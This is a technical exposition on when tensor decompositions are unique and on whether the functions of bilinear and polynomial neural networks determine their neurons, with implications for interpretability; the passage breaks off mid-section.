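Chiantini and colleagues reach 35 with a computer. Their test considers every small change to the vectors of r terms. These changes move the sum T in directions that fill a linear space H, which depends on the terms but not on their coefficients. If a generic T had a second decomposition, one could vary the coefficients of the second set of terms without changing H, and the vectors of the first set would have to move to match the changing sum. Each term of the first set would trace out a curve of rank-one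 tensors, and small movements of any tensor on the curve would still lie in H.

The program picks r random rank-one tensors, computes H and checks whether such a curve passes through one of them. If it finds none, decompositions are generically unique for that format with r or fewer terms. One successful example is enough, because the test can then fail only on a set of measure zero. Chiantini and colleagues ran the test on all formats with up to 15,000 entries, which includes cubes up to n = 24. They found generic uniqueness for every number of terms below the count, except in a short list of formats.

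The balanced exceptions are all close to the limit:

| Format | Terms | Parameters | Entries | Decompositions of a generic sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 3 | 5 | 45 | 48 | infinitely many |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 60 | 64 | finitely many, but more than one |
| 6 × 6 × 3 | 8 | 104 | 108 | finitely many, but more than one |
| n × n × 2 × 2 | 2n − 1 | 4n² − 1 | 4n² | infinitely many |
| 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 5 | 30 | 32 | finitely many, but more than one |

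Having fewer parameters than entries does not guarantee a unique decomposition, as 4 by 4 by 4 tensors of rank 6 show. Six terms have 60 free parameters and the tensor has 64 entries, yet almost every sum of six terms has another decomposition with six terms. Kruskal's theorem covers generic sums of up to five terms in this format, which is also the largest number for which generic uniqueness holds. An analyst decomposing a 4 by 4 by 4 weight tensor into six neurons could therefore find a decomposition with no others nearby and still miss an equally good one elsewhere.

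The remaining exceptions are unbalanced formats, in which one dimension is much larger than the others. Suppose an I by J by K tensor has r terms and K is at least r, as in a layer with many outputs. The exact criterion from the previous section then requires that the span of the r matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ contain no other rank-one matrix. Rank-one matrices form a set of dimension I + J − 1 in a space of dimension IJ, and a generic span of this kind begins to contain others when r exceeds (I − 1)(J − 1). Domanov and De Lathauwer prove generic uniqueness up to this number when I and J are at least 3, over both the real and the complex numbers. Above it, uniqueness fails generically over the complex numbers. A 10 by 10 by K tensor with K at least 81 can therefore have up to 81 generic terms and still decompose uniquely, compared with 35 for a 10 by 10 by 10 tensor.

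The computer test becomes impractical for large tensors because its matrix has one row for each entry of the tensor. *From non Defectivity to Identifiability* (Casarotti and Mella, 2019) replaces the test with a theorem. A format is defective for k terms if sums of k terms fill a smaller dimension than the count predicts, as in the two rows of the table with infinitely many decompositions. The theorem says that if a format is not defective for k terms, and k is more than twice the dimension of the set of rank-one tensors (ignoring overall scale), then generic sums of k − 1 terms have a unique decomposition.

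The first cube beyond the range of the computer test is n = 25. The rank-one tensors there have dimension 72, and the count allows k = 214, well above twice that dimension. Strassen and Lickteig showed in the 1980s that 3 by 3 by 3 is the only defective cube, so uniqueness up to 213 terms follows. The same argument covers every larger cube.

*Non-defectivity of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2024) shows that the same strategy works for tensors that are symmetric in some of their indices. The classification remains incomplete when a group of interchangeable indices has only one or two members. This case includes the symmetrised tensor of a bilinear layer, which has one output index and two interchangeable input indices.

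### Why a higher order leaves more room

Adding indices increases the number of entries much faster than the number of parameters per term. A tensor with ten indices of dimension 2 has 1,024 entries, about as many as the 10 by 10 by 10 tensor, but each of its terms has only 11 free parameters. Casarotti and Mella prove that decompositions with up to 92 terms are generically unique in this format.

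For a network, the order increases when neurons raise their inputs to a higher power. Consider a single output that is a sum of powers (z₁ · x)ᵈ + … + (zᵣ · x)ᵈ, where x has 10 entries. Its coefficients form a symmetric tensor of order d, and each term has 10 parameters. For squares, rotating the vectors zᵢ among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so a decomposition with two or more terms is never unique. A cubic has 220 coefficients, so parameter counting allows a unique decomposition to have at most 22 terms. A quartic has 715 coefficients, which raises the limit to 71.

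The fourth-order case also has a direct way to recover the terms. Ten variables have 55 pairwise products, counting squares. Flattening rearranges the quartic's coefficient tensor into a matrix, here 55 by 55, with a row and a column for each product. Each term (z · x)⁴ becomes a rank-one matrix built from the 55 pairwise products of the entries of z. Up to 55 of these product vectors can be linearly independent, and when they are, the rank of the full matrix equals the number of terms, even if that number is far above 10.

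The column space of this matrix is the span of the r product vectors. It depends only on the tensor, so the product vectors of any other decomposition with r terms must lie in the same space. Most vectors in the space are not product vectors, because the entries of a product vector must satisfy equations such as (z₁z₂)(z₃z₄) = (z₁z₃)(z₂z₄). For up to 45 generic terms, the space contains no product vectors other than the original ones and their multiples. The decomposition is then unique, and one can find it by searching the space. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) describes a family of efficient algorithms for fourth-order tensors that handle up to a constant times n² generic terms. The version it recommends also certifies uniqueness.

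*Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (Shi, Lindberg and Kileel, 2025) treats the given tensor as part of a larger one, built from higher powers of the same vectors, and solves for the missing entries. These entries generally satisfy nonlinear equations, but in favourable cases linear equations are enough to find them. With 10 variables, the method provably works for up to 19 generic terms, compared with 10 for simultaneous diagonalisation. The paper conjectures that the true limit grows like the square of the number of variables, and computer-assisted proofs confirm this for 3 to 18 variables. If the linear equations are enough for a particular tensor, this also proves that its decomposition is unique.

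### Finding the terms of a third-order tensor

A proof of uniqueness does not supply a method for finding the terms, and in the worst case there is little hope of a fast one. *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026) cites a construction that turns any system of polynomial equations into a third-order tensor and a number k, such that the system has a solution exactly when the tensor's rank is at most k. Computing tensor rank is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a system has a solution. However, a fast method doesn't always require uniqueness. Shi and colleagues can decompose any monomial efficiently, although monomials can have infinitely many decompositions.

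For generic n by n by n tensors, Jennrich's algorithm handles up to n terms. In that range, if T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the tensor's slices, the matrices T₂T₁⁻¹, T₃T₁⁻¹ and so on commute because they share their eigenvectors. With r > n terms they no longer commute, but they are the corner blocks of larger r by r matrices that do. Pascal Koiran used this connection in *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* to reach 4n/3 terms with only four slices. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness* explains that his method computes an auxiliary tensor from the original and applies Jennrich's algorithm to that. The method also certifies that the terms are unique.

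Kothari and colleagues go further with flattenings. The obvious flattening of a third-order tensor is an n by n² matrix, whose rank cannot exceed n and so can't reveal more than n terms. A Koszul–Young flattening repeats the slices in a larger matrix, with signs chosen so that each term contributes little to the rank. The smallest useful version takes three slices X, Y and Z and forms the 3n by 3n matrix

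```
F = (  0   Z  -Y )
    ( -Z   0   X )
    (  Y  -X   0 )
```

For a single rank-one term, the three slices are p, q and s times the same matrix abᵀ. F is then the 3 by 3 matrix that computes the cross product with (p, q, s), with each entry multiplied by abᵀ. The cross product of a vector with itself is zero, so the 3 by 3 matrix has rank 2, and so does F. A sum of r terms therefore gives F a rank of at most 2r. For generic terms, the rank is exactly 2r until it reaches 3n, the size of F, so half the rank of F is the number of terms, up to 3n/2.

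We can also use the matrix F to show that a generic 3 by 3 by 3 tensor needs at least five terms. Four terms give F a rank of at most 8, but F is 9 by 9 and invertible for a generic tensor.

With five slices, the matrix has size 10n and each term contributes rank 6, so the method can count up to 5n/3 terms. Seven slices raise the limit to 7n/4, and adding more moves it toward 2n. The matrix size grows exponentially with the number of slices, so getting very near 2n takes a lot of computation, but the running time is polynomial in n for any fixed fraction of 2n. For an n₁ by n₂ by n₃ tensor with n₁ the smallest dimension, the limit is n₂ + n₃.

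The flattening also helps find the terms. When it has the largest rank that r terms can give it, its column space is the sum of separate spaces, one from each term. The column space depends only on T, so the spaces from the terms of any other decomposition of the same length must add up to the same column space. Kothari and colleagues combine this fact with an existing algorithm that finds the rank-one matrices in a linear subspace by applying Jennrich's algorithm to a larger tensor. If the computation succeeds, it gives the terms and proves that there are no others.

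Kothari and colleagues describe their uniqueness theorem as the first of any kind to go beyond 3n/2 terms. That seems too strong, since Domanov and De Lathauwer's generic bound of 2n − 1 − √n also comes from explicit conditions on the vectors. However, those conditions are hard to check and come without an efficient algorithm.

### The range without an efficient method

For three indices of dimension 1,000, the limits are far apart:

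| Number of terms | At n = 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 | Jennrich's algorithm finds the terms and certifies uniqueness |
| 4n/3 | 1,333 | Koiran's method does the same |
| 3n/2 − 1 | 1,499 | Kruskal's theorem applies, and the polynomial-time algorithm described in the previous section finds the terms |
| just under 2n | just under 2,000 | The algorithm of Kothari and colleagues finds the terms and certifies uniqueness |
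| about n³ᐟ² | about 31,600 | Efficient algorithms find terms with random vectors |
| n³/(3n − 2) | 333,555 | Parameter count for generic uniqueness |

Between about 2,000 and 333,000 terms, a generic tensor of this format has only one decomposition, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Kothari and colleagues give some evidence that such a method will be hard to find. They prove that no Koszul–Young flattening can handle more than 2n terms in this format, and that a much broader class of flattenings, whose entries are polynomials of bounded degree in the entries of T, can't handle more than a constant times n. The commuting matrices behind Koiran's method also seem to stop being useful at 2n terms. None of this rules out a completely different algorithm.

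Tensors built from random vectors are easier to decompose than those built from generic ones because independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. A theorem about generic vectors must also cover vectors that are close together. Algorithms can exploit near-orthogonality up to about n³ᐟ² terms, ignoring logarithmic factors, and lower bounds for a large class of algorithms suggest that this is the limit. With four indices, algorithms for generic terms already reach the order of n², which is also the apparent limit for random terms. The difficulty between 2n and n³ᐟ² terms is thus specific to third-order tensors, the kind that a single bilinear layer produces.

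The tensor's shape also matters. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness* reports an efficient algorithm for up to (I − 1)(J − 1)/4 generic terms, a quarter of the number at which uniqueness ends, when the third dimension is at least as large as the number of terms. With I = J = 1,000, the limit is about 249,500 terms, and reaching it requires a third dimension at least that large. The result does not cover a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 4,000 neurons, which also has twice as many terms as the method of Kothari and colleagues can handle.

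A trained layer's weights already supply one decomposition, so it would be enough to prove that this decomposition is unique. Chiantini and colleagues adapted their test to given tensors and used it to prove that a particular 5 by 5 by 5 tensor has a unique decomposition with seven terms. Kruskal's theorem allows only six. The adapted test also requires proof that the tensor is not a singular point of the set of tensors with r terms (and their limits). This proof needs equations for the set, and mathematicians know suitable ones only when r is small. For the layer with 4,000 neurons, the generic theorem guarantees uniqueness if the weights are random, but no efficient general test can confirm it for the trained weights.

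## What the function of a bilinear layer determines

The matrices D, L and R of a bilinear layer with h neurons give a decomposition of its weight tensor T of length h. For a layer with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and random weights, Kruskal's theorem implies that this decomposition is the only one of its length if there are at most 767 neurons. A generic bound that Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) list raises this limit to 65,536 neurons.

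However, these results are about T, and the layer's function does not determine T. Two layers can compute the same function with different neurons and different tensors, even when each tensor has a unique decomposition.

### Symmetrisation

The layer contracts both input indices of T with the same x, so its function determines only the symmetrised tensor S, with entries Sᵢⱼₖ = (Tᵢⱼₖ + Tᵢₖⱼ)/2. The remainder, T − S, is antisymmetric in the input indices, and Pearce and colleagues show that an antisymmetric part contributes zero to every output.

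One can read S off the function by evaluating it at a few inputs. If eⱼ is the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, then

Sᵢⱼⱼ = yᵢ(eⱼ)  and  Sᵢⱼₖ = (yᵢ(eⱼ + eₖ) − yᵢ(eⱼ) − yᵢ(eₖ))/2.

Two layers therefore compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues base their measure of similarity between networks on the general version of this fact, for polynomials of any degree.

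Let dₙ be column n of D, and let lₙ and rₙ be row n of L and of R. Neuron n then adds the term dₙ(lₙ·x)(rₙ·x) to the output. This term is the vector dₙ times a product of two linear forms (weighted sums of the inputs). The function and S stay the same if we reorder the neurons, rescale the three vectors of a neuron by factors that multiply to 1, or exchange lₙ with rₙ. The exchange generally changes T, so exchanges alone can give a layer with h neurons up to 2ʰ different weight tensors. At best, S determines the neurons up to these three kinds of change.

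The two-neuron layer from the first section fails this test, even though its T has a unique decomposition. Its neurons compute p = x₁x₂ and q = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and its outputs are p + q and 2p − q. Now take the neuron

q′ = (2x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂).

Multiplying out gives q′ = 3p + 2q, so q′ can replace q if the output weights change to match:

y₁ = −p/2 + q′/2,  y₂ = 7p/2 − q′/2.

At x = (2, 1), p is 2 and q′ is 12, and the outputs are still 5 and 1. The function can't determine the neurons' parameters because two neurons have eight free parameters and the function has only six coefficients. Each of its two outputs has three, for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂².

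With two inputs, every quadratic form that takes both positive and negative values is a product of two linear forms. Such products are much rarer with more inputs, but the layer's function can still fail to determine its neurons. Suppose one neuron computes x₁x₂ and another computes x₂x₃, where x₂ comes from R in the first neuron and from L in the second. If their output vectors are not parallel, Kruskal's theorem makes the decomposition of T unique. But any combination ax₁x₂ + bx₂x₃ is also a product, x₂(ax₁ + bx₃). The neurons x₂(x₁ + x₃) and x₂(x₁ − x₃), with suitable output vectors, therefore give the same function. Trained neurons might well share a factor like this, for example if x₂ indicates a context in which several other inputs matter.

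### Products and squares

For a single neuron, the function determines the pair of forms. The product (l·x)(r·x) is zero exactly where l·x = 0 or r·x = 0. These are two hyperplanes (or one, if l and r are parallel), and their normals give the directions of l and r.

An analyst might prefer to work with squares, since a symmetric matrix can always be split into terms of the form zzᵀ. The identity

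(l·x)(r·x) = ¼((l + r)·x)² − ¼((l − r)·x)²

turns any neuron into a difference of two squares. Replacing l by tl and r by r/t leaves the left side unchanged but gives different squares on the right. For x₁x₂, t = 1 gives

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

while t = 2 gives

(1/16)(4x₁ + x₂)² − (1/16)(4x₁ − x₂)².

Every positive t gives another pair. Requiring the two vectors in a pair to be orthogonal singles out the pair for which tl and r/t have the same length. These vectors are the eigenvectors of the neuron's symmetrised matrix. As with the SVD, the pair is unique because the analyst requires orthogonality.

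Kruskal's theorem can't be used to prove that the squares are unique either. Splitting every neuron this way gives S as a sum of 2h rank-one terms, but each output vector appears in two of them. The factor matrix for the outputs therefore has k-rank 1, which rules out uniqueness.

### Neurons with a common output direction

Consider a layer with one output, y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. For any number s,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = (x₁ + sx₃)x₂ + x₃(x₄ − sx₂),

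because the two new terms cancel. Changing s gradually turns the original neurons into others without any effect on the output. This is only one such change. The alternatives form a family with four free parameters, even after one ignores rescaling within each neuron.

A single output therefore determines a quadratic form but not each neuron's contribution to it. Pearce and colleagues describe such a form by its eigenvectors, which a later section discusses. Extra outputs help determine the contributions only if the neurons' output vectors are not all parallel. Even in a layer with hundreds of outputs, a group of neurons with parallel output vectors behaves like a layer with one output, and its members can mix in the same way.

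A spare neuron has a similar effect. One can split the neuron d(l·x)(r·x) into

d(l·x)(r′·x) + d(l·x)((r − r′)·x)

for any vector r′ whatsoever. Usevich and colleagues prove a general version for networks whose neurons raise their input to a power. If a network can compute its function with a certain width, then adding one neuron to any hidden layer gives infinitely many ways to compute the same function. A trained layer that could manage with fewer neurons therefore can't have a unique set of them.

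### Block terms

If the members of a group can mix, an analyst can still try to identify the group as a whole. To do this, each rank-one term is replaced with a block term, which is an output vector times a low-rank matrix. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) credits the concept to De Lathauwer, who introduced it to separate mixed signals. *The condition number of many tensor decompositions is invariant under Tucker compression* (Dewaele, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven, 2021) uses a broader definition, in which a block is any small Tucker decomposition. Neither definition fixes the basis inside a block.

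Block terms suit bilinear layers because each neuron is a block term. The matrix (lrᵀ + rlᵀ)/2 has rank 2 unless l and r are parallel, so S is a sum of h blocks of rank at most 2. If these blocks are unique, the neurons are too, since each such matrix determines its pair of forms. A group of m neurons with the same output direction forms a single block of rank up to 2m. Such a block is a coarser unit than a neuron, but the function may determine it.

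*On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) collects the known conditions for uniqueness and adds new ones. No two output vectors may be parallel, and any combination of two or more of the matrices must have a higher rank than each matrix in it. The neurons x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ violate the second requirement because their combinations also have rank 2.

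The simplest sufficient condition is that no two output vectors are parallel and all 2h vectors l₁, r₁, …, lₕ, rₕ are linearly independent. Jennrich's algorithm then works with a small change. Take the neurons x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ again, but with the output vectors (1, 2) and (1, −1). The slices of S give

```
S₂S₁⁻¹ = ( 2  0   0   0 )
         ( 0  2   0   0 )
         ( 0  0  -1   0 )
         ( 0  0   0  -1 )
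```

Each eigenvalue now occurs twice, and its eigenspace is the plane spanned by one neuron's l and r. If two neurons had parallel output vectors, their eigenvalues would coincide and their planes would merge into one four-dimensional space. The method finds the number of blocks and their ranks, so an analyst doesn't need to know in advance which neurons belong together. However, with 512 inputs, at most 256 neurons can have independent l and r vectors.

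A block version of Kruskal's theorem replaces the k-rank of an input factor with k′, the largest number such that the vectors in any k′ blocks are jointly independent. If the k-rank of D and the two values of k′ sum to at least 2h + 2, the output directions are unique. If the columns of D are also independent, the whole decomposition is unique. With 512 inputs and blocks of rank 2, k′ can be at most 256. At that maximum, with 512 outputs and independent columns in D, the condition becomes h + 256 + 256 ≥ 2h + 2, which allows up to 510 neurons.

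Domanov and De Lathauwer's generic results prove uniqueness for many more terms than earlier results in some formats. For 8 by 8 by 50 tensors with one block of rank 2 and otherwise rank-one terms, they raise the limit from 8 terms to 48. But for 512 inputs and outputs, their bound is 512 neurons. The bound also assumes that the two input factors of each block are independent, whereas in a bilinear layer both factors consist of the same l and r.

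Pearce and colleagues suggest another way to split S into output vectors and matrices, which is to flatten the two input indices into one and apply the SVD. The SVD requires the output vectors to be orthogonal and doesn't limit the rank of the matrices, so it generally won't return the blocks that the neurons form.

### Squared activations

These complications disappear if each neuron squares a single weighted sum. The layer is then y = W₂(W₁x)², where the square applies to each entry. A neuron with incoming weights z and outgoing weights d contributes d(z·x)². Its matrix zzᵀ is already symmetric, so symmetrisation changes nothing. The weights form a partially symmetric CP decomposition, in which the factor matrices for the input indices are identical. Usevich and colleagues show that the network has a unique representation exactly when this decomposition is unique.

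The same holds for neurons that raise their input to the power r. Let d₀, d₁ and d₂ be the numbers of inputs, neurons and outputs. The tensor has r + 1 indices, one for the output and r for the input. Write k(W₂) for the k-rank of the output factor and k(W₁) for that of the input factor, whose columns are the rows of W₁. Kruskal's condition for r + 1 factors is

k(W₂) + r·k(W₁) ≥ 2d₁ + r.

For generic weights, the k-ranks are min(d₂, d₁) and min(d₁, d₀). Substituting these and solving for r gives the bound of Usevich and colleagues:

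r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

If the inequality holds, the architecture is globally identifiable, meaning that for generic weights, no other weights compute the same function, apart from reordered and rescaled versions. Known algorithms can then recover the weights in polynomial time. With one output and at least two neurons, the right side of the inequality is greater than 2, so squaring is never enough to satisfy it and the neurons must at least cube their input.

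For squares with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the bound becomes 2·511 ≥ 2d₁ − 512, which allows at most 767 neurons. Kruskal's theorem gives the same limit for the unsymmetrised tensor of a bilinear layer. The corresponding limit for networks with constant offsets is also 767.

### Layers of realistic width

The hidden layer of a transformer is often four times as wide as its input, so 512 inputs would feed 2,048 neurons. For the bound above to cover that width, the neurons would have to raise their input to the eighth power.

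The bound is only a sufficient condition, and Usevich and colleagues point out that stronger generic results exist. Domanov and De Lathauwer's 2014 paper proves that, with squared activations, the decomposition is generically unique for up to 991 neurons in this format. Another result allows up to 130,816 neurons, but only if there are at least as many outputs as neurons. Neither result covers a layer with 2,048 neurons and 512 outputs.

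Parameter counts allow many more neurons. A quadratic form in 512 variables has 131,328 coefficients. If a layer has more neurons than that, their products are linearly dependent and one of them is redundant. With 512 outputs, the function has 67,239,936 coefficients, so the count allows up to 43,833 bilinear neurons, with 1,534 free parameters each, or 65,728 squared neurons, with 1,023 each.

Recent theorems come close to these limits. In *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023) prove that generic sums of m terms have at most finitely many decompositions if m ≤ M/N − N, where N is the number of free parameters in each term and M is the dimension of the space containing the sums. The set of possible terms must be closed under a group of transformations, such as changes of basis for the inputs and outputs, and the space must contain no smaller subspace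 that is also closed under them.

The proof uses the directions in which a sum moves when its terms change slightly. Each new term adds N such directions, which at first are independent of those from earlier terms. Once they begin to overlap, symmetry forces the overlap to grow with every further term until the directions fill the whole space. The overlap can't exceed N, so the space is full at most N terms after the first overlap. The parameter count can be misleading only in this narrow range. *Identifiability from Moments in Independent Component Analysis Mixture Models* (2026) applies the same theorem to a problem in statistics.

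Blomenhofer and Casarotti include squared neurons among their worked examples, and their formula gives generic uniqueness for up to 64,704 neurons. They don't work out the bilinear case, but bilinear neurons satisfy their theorem's assumptions. With M = 67,239,936 and N = 1,534, a generic layer of up to 42,299 bilinear neurons has at most finitely many alternative decompositions.

A further theorem, which Blomenhofer and Casarotti take from Massarenti and Mella, turns this into full uniqueness for one neuron fewer. It requires that the directions in which a neuron's contribution can move determine the neuron, up to finitely many choices. For a bilinear neuron, these directions are

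d′(l·x)(r·x) + d((l′·x)(r·x) + (l·x)(r′·x))

for arbitrary d′, l′ and r′. Only the quadratic form (l·x)(r·x) occurs here with every possible output vector, which identifies the pair l and r. All other forms occur only with the output vector d, which identifies d. The requirement therefore holds for any layer with at least two outputs. With one output, the directions depend only on the plane that l and r span, so the requirement fails, as the mixing of x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ would suggest.

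The theorems are about complex numbers, but a generic statement of this kind carries over to real weights. For 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the limits are:

| Basis for uniqueness | Bilinear neurons | Squared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Independent input vectors, for given weights | 256 | 512 |
| Kruskal-type condition, for given weights | 510 | 767 |
| Theorems about almost all weights | 42,298 | 64,704 |
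| Parameter count | 43,833 | 65,728 |

A width of 2,048 lies between the second and third rows. If such a layer has random weights, its function determines its neurons with probability one. None of the conditions in the first two rows can apply to a particular trained layer of this width. Training may also have produced an exception to the theorem about almost all weights, such as neurons that share a factor, neurons with parallel output vectors or a redundant neuron.

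One can at least test a given layer for continuous mixing by computing the rank of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the function's coefficients with respect to the weights. Usevich and colleagues use this rank at generic weights to decide whether an architecture is finitely identifiable, meaning that generic weights have only finitely many alternatives. For a bilinear layer with 2,048 neurons, the largest possible rank is 3,141,632, the number of weights minus two rescalings per neuron. If the Jacobian reaches that rank at the trained weights, every small change to the weights other than a rescaling changes the function. The test would not detect whether a quite different set of neurons computes the same function.

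## Identifiability of deep polynomial networks

A single layer receives the input x directly, so its neurons are the only unknowns. In a deep network, the second layer receives the outputs of other neurons, so two networks could differ in every layer and still compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a deep network has only finitely many representations if each of the two-layer networks inside it does.

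Their theorems cover networks in which each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and raises every entry of the result to a fixed power, two or higher. The power can differ between layers, and the last layer only multiplies by a weight matrix. Every term of an output therefore has the same degree, the product of the powers. For example, three squaring layers give outputs of degree eight.

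As in a single layer, reordering or rescaling the neurons of a hidden layer does not change the network's function. Rescaling the neurons of one layer by different factors changes the direction of the next layer's weight vectors, but every neuron still computes the same polynomial of x, up to scale. It is therefore safer to compare two deep networks by these polynomials than by their weight vectors.

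The features of a finitely identifiable network can't be mixed gradually, as they can in the rotation problem. But the network might still have two or three unrelated sets of features, unlike a globally identifiable one.

### The localization theorem

A deep network can't be identifiable if one of its blocks of two consecutive layers isn't, because replacing the block's weights without changing the function it computes gives an alternative representation of the whole network. Conversely, the localization theorem guarantees that a deep network is finitely identifiable if every two-layer block is, where each block gets only as many inputs as the narrowest layer up to that point, counting the network's input as a layer.

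In a network with 10 inputs, hidden layers of 3, 5 and 5 neurons, and 2 outputs, the last block has 5 inputs, 5 neurons and 2 outputs. By the Kruskal-type bound from the previous section, this block is identifiable with an activation power of 2. But everything that reaches it has passed through a layer of 3 neurons, so the theorem requires the block to be identifiable with 3 inputs. The same bound requires a power of 4 in that case. Powers of 2, 3 and 4 in the three hidden layers are enough to make the whole network identifiable.

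The proof is by induction on the number of layers and uses the Jacobian, whose rank at generic weights determines whether the network is finitely identifiable. The output is W qʳ, where W is the last weight matrix, q is the vector of polynomials raised to the last power, and the power applies to each entry. Suppose that the only small changes to q and W that preserve the output are rescalings of the entries of q, which W compensates. Then any small change in the weights that preserves the output can only rescale the entries of q. The shorter network that computes q is finitely identifiable by the induction hypothesis, so the change in its weights is also trivial.

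It remains to show that q and W have this property for generic weights. One example is enough, because the Jacobian's rank takes its largest value almost everywhere. Usevich and colleagues choose weights in the earlier layers that make q very simple, so the last block inherits the identifiability of a two-layer network. The narrowest earlier layer limits how many independent variables can reach the block, so the theorem uses a reduced number of inputs.

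A Jacobian describes only small changes, so this proof can't rule out an alternative network with quite different weights. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that the networks covered by their theorem are globally identifiable. The theorem that turned finite uniqueness into full uniqueness for a single layer doesn't apply here because it covers sums of terms, not compositions of layers.

### Widths, powers and biases

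The theorem settles an earlier conjecture about networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Such networks are finitely identifiable if every layer before the output has at least two units and every activation exponent is at least 2. If the network has a single output, the exponent in the last hidden layer must be at least 3.

Networks that narrow and then widen again, such as autoencoders, must also satisfy a limit on how far they widen. If the narrowest layer has b neurons, a later hidden layer with power r can have up to r(b − 1) neurons. For b = 10 and r = 2, the limit is 18 neurons. Stronger results on generic uniqueness raise the limit for r = 2 to b(b − 1)/2, which is 45 neurons when b = 10.

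As in a single layer, a layer that uses squares and receives d numbers can be identifiable only if it has at most d(d + 1)/2 neurons. Higher powers allow more neurons. Any layer widths of at least two are finitely identifiable if each hidden layer with d neurons uses a power of at least 2d − 1, whereas the best previous bound grew with the square of d. For a layer of 512 neurons, this condition requires a power of at least 1,023, so the result is of little use for practical networks.

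Constant offsets, or biases, need a separate argument. One can carry a constant 1 through the network as an extra unit in each layer, but the enlarged weight matrices then contain fixed zeros and ones. Such matrices have measure zero among all matrices of their size, so a theorem about generic weights doesn't automatically apply to them. Usevich and colleagues adapt their proof and find that testing each block with one more input and one more neuron is enough. Networks with biases and squaring activations are again finitely identifiable if their layers never get wider.

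Biases can even make a network with a one-neuron layer identifiable. Without them, all neurons after that layer compute multiples of the same polynomial, which makes them redundant. Biases let these neurons add different constants before applying the power.

### Networks wider than their function needs

All of these results assume that the network needs all its neurons. One extra neuron in any hidden layer gives infinitely many representations, because its incoming weights can be set to zero. Its output is then always zero, so its outgoing weights can be anything.

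A dead neuron is easy to spot and doesn't affect the interpretation of the others, but subtler forms of redundancy can. Suppose the outputs of a layer's neurons are linearly dependent as polynomials of x, so that some combination c₁z₁ + … + cₕzₕ of them is zero on every input. Adding any multiple of (c₁, …, cₕ) to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer then leaves that neuron's output unchanged. An analyst who reads these weights as the strengths of connections between features could therefore get almost any answer.

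Removing superfluous neurons before interpreting a network may not leave a unique set of neurons to interpret. Usevich and colleagues point out that one could potentially prune a network with layers of 2, 4, 4 and 2 units to either 2, 3, 4 and 2 or 2, 4, 3 and 2. Both pruned networks might be identifiable, but they would describe the same function with different neurons.

### One function, two networks

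Consider two inputs, two squaring layers with two neurons each, and the outputs (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)². Usevich and colleagues give two networks that compute this function:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, before squaring | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ |
| Second layer, before squaring | x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² | x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂ |
| First output | (x₁² + x₂²)² | (x₁² + x₂²)² |
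| Second output | (x₁² − x₂²)² | (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² |

At x = (2, 1), the second-layer values are 5 and 3 in network A and 5 and 4 in network B, and both networks output 25 and 9. Neither network has a spare neuron, and each two-layer block is unique by itself. Yet the function alone does not determine which first-layer features an explanation should report. Someone explaining network A would say that it first detects x₁ and x₂ separately, while network B contains no neurons that do this.

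Graziani (2026) shows in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* that the function has exactly one other representation, whose first layer computes x₁ + ix₂ and x₁ − ix₂. This representation needs complex weights, so A and B are the only real networks of this size that compute the function.

How special is this case? Let u and v be the values of the two first-layer neurons, and let the second layer compute au² + bv² and cu² + dv². If all three weight matrices are invertible, the two outputs determine the span of the squares of these expressions. A different network must find another square in that span. The only candidate is (uv)², because any other combination of the two squares has factors that are not squares themselves. It lies in the span exactly when

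ad + bc = 0.

Network A has a = b = c = 1 and d = −1, which satisfies this equation. Almost all other choices of a, b, c and d don't, so this small architecture is globally identifiable, as the conjecture predicts.

Even when a network is unique, a very different network can explain its function almost as well. For example, if we change d to −0.999, network A becomes unique, but its outputs differ from those of network B by at most 0.002 for inputs between −1 and 1.

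### A singularity with no spare neurons

Graziani uses this example to answer a question about the geometry of such networks. The functions that an architecture can compute form a curved surface in the space of polynomials. For the architecture above, the surface has eight dimensions (12 weights minus four scale factors) and lies in a ten-dimensional space. It looks flat near most points, but at some points, called singularities, it has a crease or crosses itself.

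In the cases mathematicians had worked out completely, every singularity was a function that a smaller network could also compute. Some researchers think that singularities attract training, which would favour simpler networks. Graziani proves that the function above is a singularity, although no smaller network of the same kind computes it. Networks A and B lie on two sheets of the surface that cross at this function. Each sheet has eight dimensions, but their tangent directions together span at least nine.

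The Jacobian has rank 8, the largest possible, at each of the three representations, because each sheet is smooth by itself. A researcher who applied the rank test from the previous section to network A would correctly conclude that the weights can't change gradually, but would miss network B.

The example extends to larger networks. Graziani considers architectures with two successive squaring layers in which all hidden layers and the output have the same width, at least two, and the input is at least as wide. For each of these, he constructs a function with three inequivalent representations. Whether the function is also a singularity has to be checked separately, which he did in exact arithmetic for 19 architectures with widths up to seven. Even a network with only one hidden layer can compute the same function in two ways that share no neurons, as happens with three inputs, 14 hidden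 neurons that compute eighth powers, and one output. It is not known whether training tends towards singularities of this kind.

### Activations of high degree

Networks A and B agree because of the identity

(x₁² + x₂²)² = (x₁² − x₂²)² + (2x₁x₂)²,

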